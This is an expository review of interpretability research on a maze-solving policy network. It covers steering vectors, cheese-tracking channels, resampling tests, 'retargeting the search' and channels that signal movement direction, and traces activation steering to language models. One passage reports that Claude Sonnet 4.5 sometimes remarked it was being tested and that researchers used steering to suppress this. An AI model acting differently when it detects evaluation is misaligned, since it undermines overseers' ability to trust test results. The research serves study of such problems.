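The team subtracted the cheese vector in 100 mazes (seeds 0 to 99) and recorded the action probabilities at the decision square. The median probability of the move towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the move towards the top right rose substantially, while the probability of staying put or turning back hardly changed. The move towards the cheese became noticeably more likely in only one maze, where its probability rose by 0.005.

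Editing thousands of activations might reduce cheese-seeking simply by damaging the network. To check this, the researchers added random numbers about as large as the entries of the cheese vector. This broke the policy, leaving short arrows that pointed in all directions, whereas after they subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse still walked purposefully to the top right. The control is imperfect because the random numbers alter the whole 16×16 grid, while the cheese vector alters only the part around the cheese. A cheese vector from a different maze is a better comparison. Subtracting seed 0's vector in seed 3 had no effect, so a vector with the right size and structure is harmless if it comes from a maze with the cheese somewhere else.

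A vector from one maze does work in another maze with cheese in the same place. Seed 795 has different walls and colours from seed 0, but its cheese is at the same position in the picture, and seed 0's vector made the mouse ignore it. This was a fairly easy test, because the mouse was only weakly attracted to that cheese to begin with. The transfer often succeeded when the cheese was up to two squares away in each direction, but not beyond that. Since one activation covers about one and a half squares, a shift of two squares moves the cheese's effect on the activations by little more than one position, and the old vector still cancels much of it.

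Adding the cheese vector, on the other hand, did almost nothing. The mouse was no more likely to go to the cheese than before.

### Weaker motivation or local blindness

Adding the vector did not make the mouse keener on cheese, and a vector from one maze did not generally work in others. Both results contradict the team's first guess, that the vector measured a general motivation to seek cheese. On that view, subtracting the vector would weaken the motivation and adding it would strengthen it.

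Peli Grietzer proposed instead that the subtraction stops the network from detecting cheese at one location. On this account, the vector is a local signal for "cheese here". Subtracting it where there is cheese removes the signal, and adding it does little because the network has already detected the cheese. This would also explain why the vector transfers between mazes exactly when the cheese is in about the same place.

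The researchers then compared removing the cheese from the maze, with the network unmodified, to leaving the cheese in place and subtracting the vector. If the subtraction only hides the cheese, the two vector fields should be identical. They were practically identical in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is a good approximation to what the vector does but does not fully describe it. Seed 7 is a simple U-shaped maze. If it is as small as its shape suggests, the mouse, its starting square and the cheese are always close together, and the subtraction is least exact when they are.

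This comparison is weaker evidence for blindness than it looks, because a network that detected the cheese but attached no value to it would also behave as if the cheese weren't there. The match in seeds 0 and 12 shows that the subtraction leaves no residual effect, such as a tendency to avoid the cheese, but it can't distinguish a lack of interest from a lack of information. The transfer results do more to distinguish the two, because a general loss of interest would not depend on where the cheese is. Where the subtraction is exact, the cause must be a lack of information, because the later layers receive no trace of the cheese.

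The blindness account explains the failure of addition less well. Turner found that in a sister network, trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 squares, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in seed 0. Detecting cheese is evidently not all-or-nothing in that network, and a stronger signal can attract the mouse more.

The vector's transfer from seed 0 to seed 795 also suggests that the first eight convolutions mostly register where the cheese is, and that any computation of a route through the maze happens later. If the network had already spread a signal from the cheese along the open corridors by this layer, the signal in seed 0 would follow that maze's corridors, and subtracting it in seed 795 would remove activations in the wrong places. One pair of mazes can't establish that route-finding happens later, particularly as the vector might change the mouse's choice by cancelling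 only part of the signal.

A reader of the team's first blog post suggested using the subtraction to find the layer where planning starts. Subtracting the pixel difference between the two pictures paints over the cheese, so the method must work on the image itself. On this view, it should keep working while the network is still decoding the image and fail once planning starts. Turner had tried the subtraction at every available layer and picked the one used here because its results looked interesting. He told another reader, from memory, that the method worked well only at that layer. This is puzzling because each activation in an earlier layer depends on a smaller patch of the image, so the subtraction should be exact more often there. A systematic comparison of layers would be useful, although a failure in a late layer could also mean that the network's responses to the cheese and to the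 mouse had become entangled for reasons unrelated to planning.

### The top-right vector

In March 2023, a colleague told Turner that if the technique was as general as he hoped, the maze network should contain more than one such vector. He had failed to find others in January. This time he thought for five minutes, and his first idea worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

The idea came from an observation of Grietzer's. The mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when the top-right square it can reach is closer to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner therefore took a maze $m$ and made a copy $m'$ with an extra corridor leading to that corner. He left the cheese where it was, put the mouse on its starting square in both mazes, and subtracted:

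$$v_{\text{top-right}}=A(m',c,s_0)-A(m,c,s_0)$$

The paper's main text prints the subtraction in the opposite order and leaves the cheese out of the modified maze, but its appendix and Turner's account both give the version above. The extra corridor has to connect to the rest of the maze. An isolated open square in the corner didn't work.

He then added this vector while the mouse walked through the original maze, without the extra corridor. In seed 0, the mouse normally settles on the right-hand side far below the corner, but with the vector added it went all the way up. Seeds 2 and 22 gave similar results. Over the same 100 mazes, adding the vector made the mouse more likely to move towards the top right at the decision square. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and there was none in seed 1, which is only 3×3.

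The size of the coefficient mattered surprisingly little. In seed 0, a coefficient of 0.5 had a minor effect and a coefficient of 1 had a strong one. At 5, the mouse still went up the right-hand column, and even at 10 its behaviour was still roughly reasonable. At 20, the mouse mostly went down or left.

Subtracting the vector had practically no effect, and Turner could not explain why. The blindness account of the cheese vector suggests that subtracting a signal for an open corridor may change little where there is already a wall, just as adding a signal for cheese changes little where the network already detects cheese. Both edits push the activations further in the direction the picture had already moved them.

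A reader of Turner's post also interpreted the successful edit this way. Suppose the mouse's utility is $x+y$, where $x$ and $y$ are how far right and up it is, plus 10 if it finds the cheese. The vector might leave these values unchanged and make the network respond as if a path led to the top right corner, where $x+y$ is highest. Mini and colleagues preferred the explanation that the network tracks a priority for going to the top right, which the vector raises. Another reader thought the vector might adjust the weights of competing heuristics, which would explain why it transfers between mazes.

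The vector's effects in other mazes favour the first reader's idea that its signal is tied to a place in the picture. The vector from seed 0 worked in seed 2, and in seed 28 it made the mouse go up and then right, though not quite into the corner. But when Turner computed a vector in the tiny seed 1 maze and added it in the larger seed 60 maze, the mouse went to the middle. A general priority for the top right should have sent it to the top right of seed 60. A signal tied to a place in the picture would send it to the middle, because a 3×3 maze sits in the middle of the picture, so its top-right corner is near the centre of a large maze. This is only one example, and the explanation assumes that the extra corridor in seed 1 was near the small maze itself.

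The two vectors also work together. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same maze, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the edits didn't interfere. The lack of interference is less surprising at the edited layer, because each vector mostly alters the part of the grid around its own location, and the two parts barely overlap if the cheese is far from the corner. Later layers could still have mixed the two signals badly, but they didn't in the mazes shown.

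### Separate targets, unknown route-finding

With the cheese signal gone, the mouse still navigates to the top right corner of the maze, so its pursuit of the corner doesn't depend on detecting the cheese. Strengthening the pull of the corner also doesn't restore its interest in cheese. The two influences are therefore partly separable, as shard theory would predict.

An agent with internal search would respond to these interventions in the same way. Removing the cheese from its list of targets would make it find a route to the corner, and making the corner look more accessible would make it go there more often. Such an agent could maximize the reader's formula as a single objective, so these experiments, like the regressions, don't rule out one fixed goal with several terms.

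Deleting the cheese from the picture would also have shown that the mouse can go to the corner without it. Subtracting the cheese vector further shows that, halfway through the network, the response to the cheese is local, similar in different mazes, and easy to remove without badly disrupting the rest of the computation. This helps to explain how the network selects a target, but explains little about how the remaining seven convolutions and the dense layer get the mouse through the walls.

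The seed 60 result is the most suggestive about route-finding. The mouse walked competently to the middle of a large maze, though neither the cheese nor the corner was attracting it there. If that happened in many mazes, it would mean the network can find routes to places that were rarely or never its destination in training. The cheese vector can't test this, because it only removes a target.

Edits of this kind also may not show how the network normally works. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the later study of an agent that collects keys, tried the same sort of steering and found it far less effective than adding one constant to every activation in a layer. The constant redirected the agent to another key while leaving its navigation largely intact. But the study warns that even a reliable edit may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally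 uses to choose a target.

### From mazes to language models

After seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes in January 2023, Turner conjectured that similar arithmetic could change important properties of language models. For example, one could record a model's activations on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice replies, take the difference, and add this "niceness vector" whenever the model runs. He gave a 60% chance that such edits could quickly change a language model's values, lowered it to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% in March.

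Turner and his colleagues published a version of the method for the language model GPT-2-XL in May 2023. In one example, they recorded the model's activations on the word "wedding" and added them to its activations on "I love dogs". Contrastive activation addition, which a group including Turner applied to Llama 2 in January 2024, averages the activation differences over many pairs of prompts. The maze work led Turner's team to the method, but *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) traces the approach both to his group and to Subramani and colleagues, who had extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022.

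Activation steering has since become a practical research tool. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the Alignment Forum, reports that Anthropic's researchers used it in 2025 when assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model sometimes remarked that it was being tested, and the researchers used steering to make such remarks less frequent so they could examine how the model behaved without them.

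The method has not proved reliable. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three steering methods related to activation addition on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes in its review of earlier work that, even in a single model, a vector that works on some inputs can fail or have the opposite effect on others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) lists the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer among the factors that affect success. It investigates whether researchers can predict from the original activations if a vector will work, for instance by measuring how cleanly the two sets of examples separate.

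## Channels that track the cheese and can be used to steer

The cheese vector spans all 128 channels of the layer, so it doesn't show which ones matter. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that the vector affected and noticed that channel 55's activations were positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. He then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less attracted to the cheese, and the rest of its behaviour stayed the same.

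Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels by eye and picked out eleven with patterns that moved when the cheese moved: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. In channel 55, the activation at the cheese is usually around 0.6, and negative activations are around −0.2. If the cheese moves three squares left, the positive patch moves about two positions left, because the channel's 16×16 grid is coarser than the 25×25 maze.

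This method finds only patterns that a person would recognise, so it would miss a channel that encoded the cheese's position in a less obvious way. It also can't show that the eleven channels affect the mouse, because the later layers might not use them.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

Turner's team hypothesized that the eleven channels affect the mouse's moves only by encoding the cheese's position in the picture. If so, replacing the activations in these channels with those from a completely different maze would not change the mouse's behavior, as long as the cheese was in the same place in both. This replacement is called resampling. The reasoning comes from causal scrubbing, a method that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 for testing claims about what the parts of a network compute.

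To run the test on a maze, the researchers generate a second maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place. They run the network on the second maze and store the activations of the eleven channels. Then they run it on the first maze, overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values and run the remaining layers. For comparison, they repeat this with a second maze that has its cheese somewhere else.

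Mini and colleagues did this in 200 mazes and recorded whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the source maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. If the eleven channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure would be zero, so they must also carry some information about other things, such as the walls, that occasionally changes the decision.

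The hypothesis could be true even though the figure is 40% rather than close to 100%. The new cheese position may lie down the same branch as the old one, or the mouse may head for the corner in both cases. The other 117 channels also come from the original picture, and some may contain information about the real cheese.

The effect of transplanted activations also depends on where the cheese was in the source maze. When it was near the top-right corner, the mouse went to the same place in its own maze, but when it was in the bottom right, the mouse mostly ignored that location and went to the top right. Real cheese also has less effect when it is far from the top-right corner, so the transplanted activations seem to affect the mouse much as cheese in that position would.

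The researchers' other measure gave a less impressive result. They placed the mouse on every open square of 30 mazes and averaged how much resampling changed the action probabilities. As a control, they resampled eleven randomly chosen channels not on their list.

| Measure | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest action at the decision square changes (eleven tracking channels, 200 mazes) | 11% | 40% |
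| Average shift in action probabilities (eleven tracking channels, 30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average shift in action probabilities (eleven random channels, 30 mazes) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese affects how much resampling the tracking channels disturbs the policy, but it hardly matters for the random channels, as the hypothesis predicts. Turner had expected a clearer result, though. Resampling the tracking channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have been harmless, yet it disturbed the policy more than resampling the random channels did. Keeping the cheese in the same place also reduced the disturbance from resampling the tracking channels by less than a third.

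The researchers suspect that they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the mouse, so that any change to them, relevant or not, has a larger effect. Results for single channels support this. Resampling channel 55 shifts the probabilities by 0.31% when the cheese is elsewhere and 0.18% when it is in the same place, whereas resampling channel 52, which they chose at random, shifts them by 0.06% in both cases. The stronger influence explains why the tracking channels do worse than the controls, but not why more than half of channel 55's effect remains when the cheese hasn't moved.

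Averaging over the whole maze can also hide a large change in the mouse's route. Suppose that on one square out of 100, the mouse switches from certainly going right to certainly going up. It may now end up somewhere else, but the average shift is at most 1%. A shift of 1% on every square would give the same average and make almost no difference to where the mouse goes. In the seed 60 maze, the team resampled only four of the channels from a maze with its cheese elsewhere. The average shift was 1.0%, but the vector field turned away from the real cheese and towards the cheese's position in the other maze.

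A reader of the team's first blog post suggested instead comparing where the mouse would end up in the long run, calculated from the action probabilities. Looking only at the decision square is a simpler way to count the changes that matter, so the 40% and 11% figures are the better evidence. A control would strengthen them, since modifying eleven random channels might also change the decision in some mazes.

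### Steering with a single activation

If the later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, moving the channel's patch of positive activations should change where the mouse goes. Turner tested this by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, at a position he chose in channel 55, to +5.5 and letting the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

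The edit doesn't work everywhere. In seed 0, it was reliable in the top half of the maze and less so in the bottom half. The researchers also edited all eleven channels at once in three randomly generated mazes, without selecting for good results, and couldn't redirect the mouse in one of them. One researcher guessed from experience that, in large mazes, such an edit would succeed about half the time for the top left and about 14% of the time for the bottom right.

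TurnTrout had asked readers to predict such results. Of the five who gave figures on steering, four thought it at least 50% likely that changing some easily interpretable activation would change where the mouse goes, and the fifth's answer depended on which layer the question meant. The five gave a 1% to 40% chance that hand-editing at most 0.01% of the activations would be enough to send the mouse to a range of places in three-quarters of mazes. The team's results don't clearly meet that standard, because success depends heavily on where the target is. One of the five had foreseen this difficulty, writing that if an early layer had a "cheese channel", editing it should be easy, and that the core question was whether the edit would trigger a general cheese-finding circuit even in a different quadrant of the maze.

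Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The team said it didn't know how to steer reliably with channel 42.

The negative activations in channel 55 appear to matter little. The researchers set the channel to −0.2 everywhere except at the target, where they put a large positive value, and the mouse followed the target about as well as before. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, whose positive patch the edit had erased. The next residual block begins by setting negative values to zero, so these values can reach later layers only through the connection that bypasses the block.

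### Measuring how well it works

To measure success, Mini and colleagues needed a score that they could compare between near and distant targets. The probability of walking straight to a target shrinks with every step, even if the mouse is doing well. If each step along a 20-step path has a probability of 0.9, the mouse completes the path without a deviation only 12% of the time. The researchers therefore took the geometric mean of the step probabilities, which they call the normalized path probability:

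$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t\mid\pi)=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $s_0,\dots,s_t$ are the squares on the only direct path from the start to the target, $a_i$ is the action that leads from one to the next, and $t$ is the number of steps. For a three-step path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is 0.71. The 20-step path above scores 0.9.

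The score can differ widely from the chance that the mouse arrives. Suppose that on a ten-step path the mouse takes nine of the steps with probability 0.99 each, but takes the correct turn at a fork with probability 0.01. The score is 0.63, although the mouse almost always goes the wrong way. A mouse that steps forward with probability 0.63 and otherwise stays put also scores 0.63, but it always arrives eventually.

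The researchers removed the cheese from each maze, targeted each open square in turn and calculated the score with the edit in place. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. Putting real cheese on the target square without editing the network worked better than either edit.

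The team concluded from this last result that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found. That is likely, but the gap could also come from how the eleven channels were edited, since the edit changes one activation in each channel and real cheese can change up to 100. The later layers may respond to the whole pattern around the cheese, which a single high value doesn't reproduce.

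The scores were lower in larger mazes, whichever channels the researchers edited. In their first blog post, they had the opposite impression because the largest of their three random mazes seemed the easiest to steer in. The later measurements are more reliable because they covered 100 mazes.

Steering also works much less well when the target is far from the mouse's usual route. Mini and colleagues edited the seven tracking channels they considered effective, setting one activation in each to +2.3. They grouped the target squares by path distance from the route between the start and the top-right corner. The average score was about 0.9 for squares on the route. It fell below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away and levelled out at about 0.2, the score a mouse would get by choosing among its five actions at random.

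The mouse tends to follow the route even without the edit, so high scores there are weak evidence of the edit's effect. The researchers therefore also divided each score by the score of the unedited network. The ratio reached about 5 for squares near the route and declined further away, but stayed above 1 at every distance. The edit does steer the mouse toward distant squares, but the effect is usually too weak for the mouse to reach them.

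### Values the network never produces

An activation of +5.5 is about nine times channel 55's normal value at the cheese. The researchers tuned it by hand on the seed 0 maze and kept it because larger values than normal worked better. The later layers probably never received such a large activation during training, so the edit might steer the mouse through a mechanism that the network doesn't use when it processes real cheese.

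Setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese, so at normal strength this channel is one modest influence among several. A single activation can steer the mouse only when researchers raise it above its normal strength. The increase may compensate for the channels they left unchanged. If the later layers roughly add up the tracking channels, and the other channels reach similar values, then 5.5 in one channel contributes about as much as 0.6 in each of nine channels. Nobody has checked whether the later layers add up the channels this way.

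The edit of all eleven channels is less open to this objection because its value of +1.0 is much closer to the normal range, and it steers the mouse slightly better. Resampling avoids the problem of size because all its values come from the network's own response to a real picture, and the mouse still changes course. The combination of values is unusual, since the eleven channels indicate cheese in one place while the other 117 come from a picture with cheese in another, but no single channel contains anything abnormal. Resampling is therefore better evidence that the network normally uses these channels, while the +5.5 edit mainly shows how far someone can alter the network's behavior.

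### A motivation or a belief

A reader of the blog post asked why the team called channel 55 a motivation and not a belief. The reader argued that a belief about the cheese's location is what should change when someone moves the cheese.

Grietzer replied that the channels seem to start different cheese-seeking computations. Channels 42 and 88 both track the cheese, but each appears to make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. The belief reading suggests instead that the whole network uses a single record of a fact. The team also had evidence that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. The evidence came from integrated gradients, a technique for tracing an output back to the activations that contributed to it.

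Turner himself replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the whole cheese-seeking part of the computation. He also argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivations, so someone who examines them one at a time will always be tempted to ask where the real motivation is.

The reader accepted this but argued that editing beliefs and editing values would differ in practice. In a more capable system that makes complicated plans, editing a belief would not reliably produce a given behaviour, such as putting red balls in a blue basket, because the system's response to the false belief would depend on its values. Editing those values, if they existed as a separate part, could give much more dependable control. Turner answered that he was less interested in this kind of control than in understanding how learned motivations are built and using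 that knowledge to design better training.

The steering results fit the belief reading better. Like cheese, the mark attracts the mouse strongly near the route to the corner and weakly far from it, and real cheese on the same square generally works better. This would be expected if the edit made the network wrongly represent cheese at the marked place, and later layers then determined how strongly the mouse pursued it. If the edit had given the mouse a new goal, the mouse might be expected to go to the marked place even where it would ignore cheese.

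One forecaster in TurnTrout's questionnaire drew this distinction before seeing any results. The questionnaire asked whether one could change where the mouse was trying to go without harming its general ability to solve mazes. The forecaster gave this a probability of about 12%, if it meant something less trivial than "editing where it perceives the cheese".

Grietzer's observation is still a problem for a simple version of the belief reading, because a channel that works only in some parts of the maze is more than a record of the cheese's position. In a network this small, the same activation may both locate the cheese and help determine how strongly it attracts the mouse. The safest conclusion about target selection is that these channels supply one possible target. The choice between that target and the corner depends at least partly on how later layers process the channels' output.

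### Retargeting the search

The team's blog post called the single-activation edit "locally retargeting the search". The phrase comes from John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. His *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposed using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to set an AI system's goal directly.

Wentworth's plan assumes that the system has an internal concept of what people want it to pursue, such as its user's intentions, and that training has given it a general-purpose internal search process that can work towards many different targets. Researchers would find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. This would remove the problem that a system may learn a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. People would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough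 to try on a superintelligence.

The phrase Turner's team borrowed partly fits their work. They found an internal representation of a target and changed it by hand, and the mouse headed somewhere else without any retraining. But they never identified a search process, which was the middle step of Wentworth's plan. They wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of the tracking channels. In the later discussion, Turner said he did not think retargeting the search would be very practical for AI systems with general human-level abilities.

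Commenters on Wentworth's post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, had already disputed whether trained systems contain a search process of this kind. One argued that search is inefficient compared with learned heuristics. A system might consider ten plans or a million, but most of the work would be deciding which plans to consider, and retargeting the final comparison would not change that.

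Wentworth replied with an example from mazes. A*, a standard search algorithm, explores routes in order of the distance already covered plus an estimate of the distance remaining. The straight-line distance to the target, ignoring walls, is a usable estimate. This method works for any start and any target, so the search still works if the target moves. The commenter doubted that training would produce anything so general, because training a system that always pursues the same goal should build in shortcuts that work only for that goal.

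Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized ways of judging who is winning. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible at any one point in the game, the search would still run, but the judgments that make it fast and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

The maze network received its reward only in the top-right block, so it could have learned shortcuts for getting there. Mini and colleagues found that steering works well near the usual route and badly far from it, as we would expect if the network relies on such shortcuts to find its way. But the result could also arise because the corner still attracts the mouse during these tests, and the further a target lies from the usual route, the more steering has to overcome that attraction. Telling the two explanations apart would require switching off the attraction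 and repeating the measurements. Subtracting the top-right vector would be the obvious way to switch it off, but that edit had practically no effect.

### What a movable target shows

A system that plans a route must represent its destination somewhere, so a researcher who finds and overwrites that representation can send the system elsewhere. But a system that can be steered doesn't necessarily plan. A toy car that always turns towards whichever of its two light sensors receives more light will follow a lamp anywhere in an open room without planning. Its weakness appears only when an obstacle, such as a sofa, is between it and the lamp.

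The maze version of the toy car is a rule that, at each square, takes the open direction that leads most nearly towards the marked square. Suppose the mark is three squares up and one to the right of a fork, where the corridor going up ends after two squares and the one going right winds round to the mark. The rule would send the mouse up into the dead end, where it would stay stuck, while a network that computed the route would send it right. If a straight corridor led to the mark, both would send the mouse along it, so a successful edit would not distinguish between them.

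The published averages combine both kinds of target. They also obscure the forks where the difference would be visible, because a single wrong turn barely lowers a long path's score. The team calculated action probabilities for every target square in 100 mazes, which should be enough to separate the cases. One would select the targets whose route initially leads away from them and look only at the first step after the fork.

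Success on those targets would rule out the simplest rule, but a slightly better rule could also avoid short dead ends. A harder test would use the forecaster's maze with two long branches and move the mark instead of the cheese, so that the picture stays the same. If the branches end a few squares apart with a wall between them, moving the mark from one end to the other would change the correct turn at the fork but hardly change the mark's direction from it. The ends would have to be at least three or four squares apart, because one activation covers about one and a half squares and a mark between them would be ambiguous.

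## Channels that signal which way to move

The cheese-tracking channels halfway through the network mark a location, but the mouse also needs a direction to move in. Some channels in the last convolutional layer, seven convolutions later, signal that direction. Jan Betley found them while investigating why the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. He published the work in July 2023 as *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, his final project on ARENA, a training programme in AI safety engineering.

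### Mazes that differ by one wall

Betley made two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall. The path to the cheese starts with a step up in one maze and a step to the right in the other. He ran the network on both and compared the activations. Parts of the network that responded very differently to the two mazes were candidates for what distinguishes "up to the cheese" from "right to the cheese", and he could rule out any that responded identically. Channel 121 of the last convolutional layer showed the largest effect.

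Each channel in this layer is an 8×8 grid, and the network has already set negative values to zero, so Betley added up the 64 activations. He also rotated the pair of mazes so that each direction was correct in two of the eight resulting mazes. The table gives the sums for channels 121 and 21, two of the channels he looked at.

| Correct first step in the two mazes | Channel 121 | Channel 21 |
|---|---|---|
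| Up / right | 36.7 / 1.9 | 0.0 / 0.8 |
| Right / down | 10.4 / 6.1 | 0.0 / 34.5 |
| Down / left | 1.4 / 1.7 | 28.3 / 22.8 |
| Left / up | 2.4 / 35.3 | 32.1 / 0.6 |

Channel 121 is high when the mouse should go up, and channel 21 when it should go down or left. Among the ten channels with the largest effects, Betley labelled 71 "up", 73 "right", 112 "left", and 17 and 123 "down". Channel 35 seemed to signal "up or left" and channel 7 "up or right". Channel numbers restart in each layer, so this isn't the channel 7 that tracks the cheese. He checked only 121 and 73 on random mazes, where the labels still fit, and he says he did not pick those two because they gave good results.

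Adding up a channel discards where in the grid its high values are. Betley also looked at their locations, and the only pattern he found was that they occur around the mouse. This pattern matters for route-finding, though he didn't think it mattered for his purposes. It means that the convolutions have already brought at least some information about direction into the mouse's part of the grid before the dense layer receives it. In principle, the dense layer could instead have received a map with the cheese marked on it and worked out the direction itself.

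### What happens at the fork

Betley tested whether the mouse acts on the signal by putting it on the decision square of random 25×25 mazes and keeping those in which channel 121 summed to more than 30. In mazes like those in training, a sum that high means the cheese is almost certainly up. He collected 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 block and 1,000 with it elsewhere, and recorded whether "up" was the mouse's most likely move. He made the same comparison for channel 73 and "right". In the table, "signalled branch" means the branch that starts with a step in the channel's direction.

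| Channel and cheese position | Signalled branch leads to cheese: mouse takes it | Mouse doesn't | Signalled branch leads to corner: mouse takes it | Mouse doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (up), inside the block | 99.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 121 (up), outside the block | 34.7% | 4.4% | 60.4% | 0.5% |
| 73 (right), inside the block | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 73 (right), outside the block | 33% | 0% | 65% | 2% |

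With the cheese outside the block, the mouse still goes up in 95% of the mazes where channel 121 is high, but up now leads to the cheese in only 39% of them and to the corner in the other 61%. Betley concludes that the final layers respond to the channel as before, but that the channel has become unreliable. The results for channel 73 are very similar, which makes sense because up and right play equivalent roles on the way from the bottom left to the top right.

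The contrast between the two kinds of maze is probably overstated. Betley points out that when the cheese is in the block, the decision square tends to be closer to both the cheese and the corner, and he did not control for this. He also doesn't report how often the upward branch leads to the cheese across all mazes with the cheese outside the block, regardless of the channel's value. If the branch leads to the cheese in about 39% of the mazes where it leads to either the cheese or the corner, then a high value in these mazes only indicates that the branch leads to one of the two, and the channel doesn't favour the corner.

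Another plot shows that channel 121 is less likely to indicate the way to the cheese the further the cheese is from the top-right corner. In regressions by Mini and colleagues, this distance was also the best predictor of the mouse's choices. The network therefore makes much of the choice between cheese and corner before the dense layer, at least in mazes where one of these channels is high.

The first row of the table contains the best evidence about route-finding. With the cheese inside the block, the cheese and the corner are at most four squares apart horizontally and vertically. From a distant fork, they lie in almost the same direction, and only the walls determine which branch leads to the cheese and which to the corner. A rule such as "go up if the target is mostly upwards" would often choose wrongly there, while channel 121 was wrong in five of 1,000 mazes.

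This result would be more impressive if many of the forks were far from the block, but Betley's own caveat suggests that many were close. His selection also leaves out every maze in which up was correct but the channel stayed low, so a channel that becomes active only at easy forks could score almost perfectly without computing a route. Someone could settle the matter by sorting the mazes by how far the fork is from the block and counting misses as well as false alarms.

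### Switching channels off

To test whether a high value in channel 121 helps cause the decision to go up or merely accompanies it, Betley set the whole channel to zero and ran the mouse through 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. He reasoned that the mouse should do better without the channel, because it rarely needs to go up in such mazes but the channel often pushes it up anyway. He used 15×15 mazes because the mouse almost never reaches cheese in that corner of 25×25 mazes.

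The mouse reached the cheese in 40% of the mazes with the original network and in 52% with channel 121 switched off. Both versions succeeded in 36.6% of the mazes and both failed in 42.2%. Only the edited network succeeded in 15.7% (157 mazes), and only the original succeeded in 3.5% (35 mazes). If the difference were due to chance, these two counts should be about equal, and they are much too far apart for that.

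The channel therefore pushes the mouse upwards. The experiment is weaker evidence that the channel carries information about the route, because any edit that made "up" slightly less likely everywhere might also help a mouse whose cheese is at the bottom right. Betley did not try such an edit for comparison, or test mazes with the cheese at the end of an upward branch, where switching off the channel should hurt performance. The mouse must still have been able to go up when the route required it, presumably because other channels, such as 71, also push it upwards.

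Betley then set sixteen channels to zero at once, choosing the ones that seemed most important in his original pair of mazes. The arrows in the vector field changed a lot, but the mouse still went to the cheese. He concluded only that the information is spread over many channels. He tried this on a single maze, and he considered it a poor test because some channels are never near zero in normal operation. Channel 7, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55, so the later layers don't normally receive a zero from it. Resampling the channels from another maze would avoid this problem.

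### Adding up the pushes

Betley proposed that the network contains many components, each of which responds to different features of the maze and pushes for a particular action. The last layers add up the pushes. If the total for the step towards the cheese is larger than the total for the step towards the corner, the mouse goes to the cheese. In its simplest form, the score of action $a$ would be

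$$z_a=b_a+\sum_k w_{a,k}\,c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the sum of channel $k$, $w_{a,k}$ is how strongly that channel pushes for the action, and $b_a$ is a constant. The action with the highest score is the most likely. Suppose that at some fork, "up" receives 35 from channel 121 and 10 from other channels, while "right" receives 40 in total. The mouse will probably go up, by 45 to 40. With channel 121 switched off, it will probably go right, by 40 to 10. (The real network has a dense layer before the policy head, so the pushes need not combine so simply.)

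A commenter on the post called this basically a shard theory picture. Betley agreed that the theory fits well, and said he hadn't been thinking of it when he wrote the post. But channels 121 and 73 each push in one direction, whichever target lies that way, so they are not a cheese shard and a corner shard. If the network has separate influences for the two targets, they must act on these channels from upstream, and Betley's results don't show them.

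It isn't clear that the network chooses between cheese and corner in the final sum. When channel 121 or 73 is high, the mouse moves in the direction that channel signals at least 95% of the time, so the other components seldom outweigh it. All the components may reflect a choice already made in earlier layers. One could check this at forks where one target is up and the other is to the right. Both channels should often be high there if the choice happens in the final sum, but usually only one should be if it happens earlier.

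Betley acknowledged that his hypothesis moves the puzzle to an earlier point in the network, because it doesn't explain why the components respond to the path to the corner at all. He offered what he called a wild guess: early in training, the mouse may have learned to go to the corner because that usually brought it close to the cheese. Training would then have gradually taught it to go to the cheese itself, and may have ended once it did so reliably, before the older habit had entirely disappeared.

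Betley also wondered how much his findings depend on the maze generator. If we number rows and columns from 0, squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always wall, so the mouse comes to forks only on the even-even squares and can only go forwards or back between them. In effect, a 25×25 maze is a 13×13 grid of rooms with 168 openings between them. He suspected that the network might have separate circuits for horizontal and vertical passages, and that a network trained on less regular mazes might have no clean "up" channel. The regularity doesn't undermine the experiment with channel 121, but it is a reason not to expect such clean channels elsewhere.

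### Between the cheese and the direction

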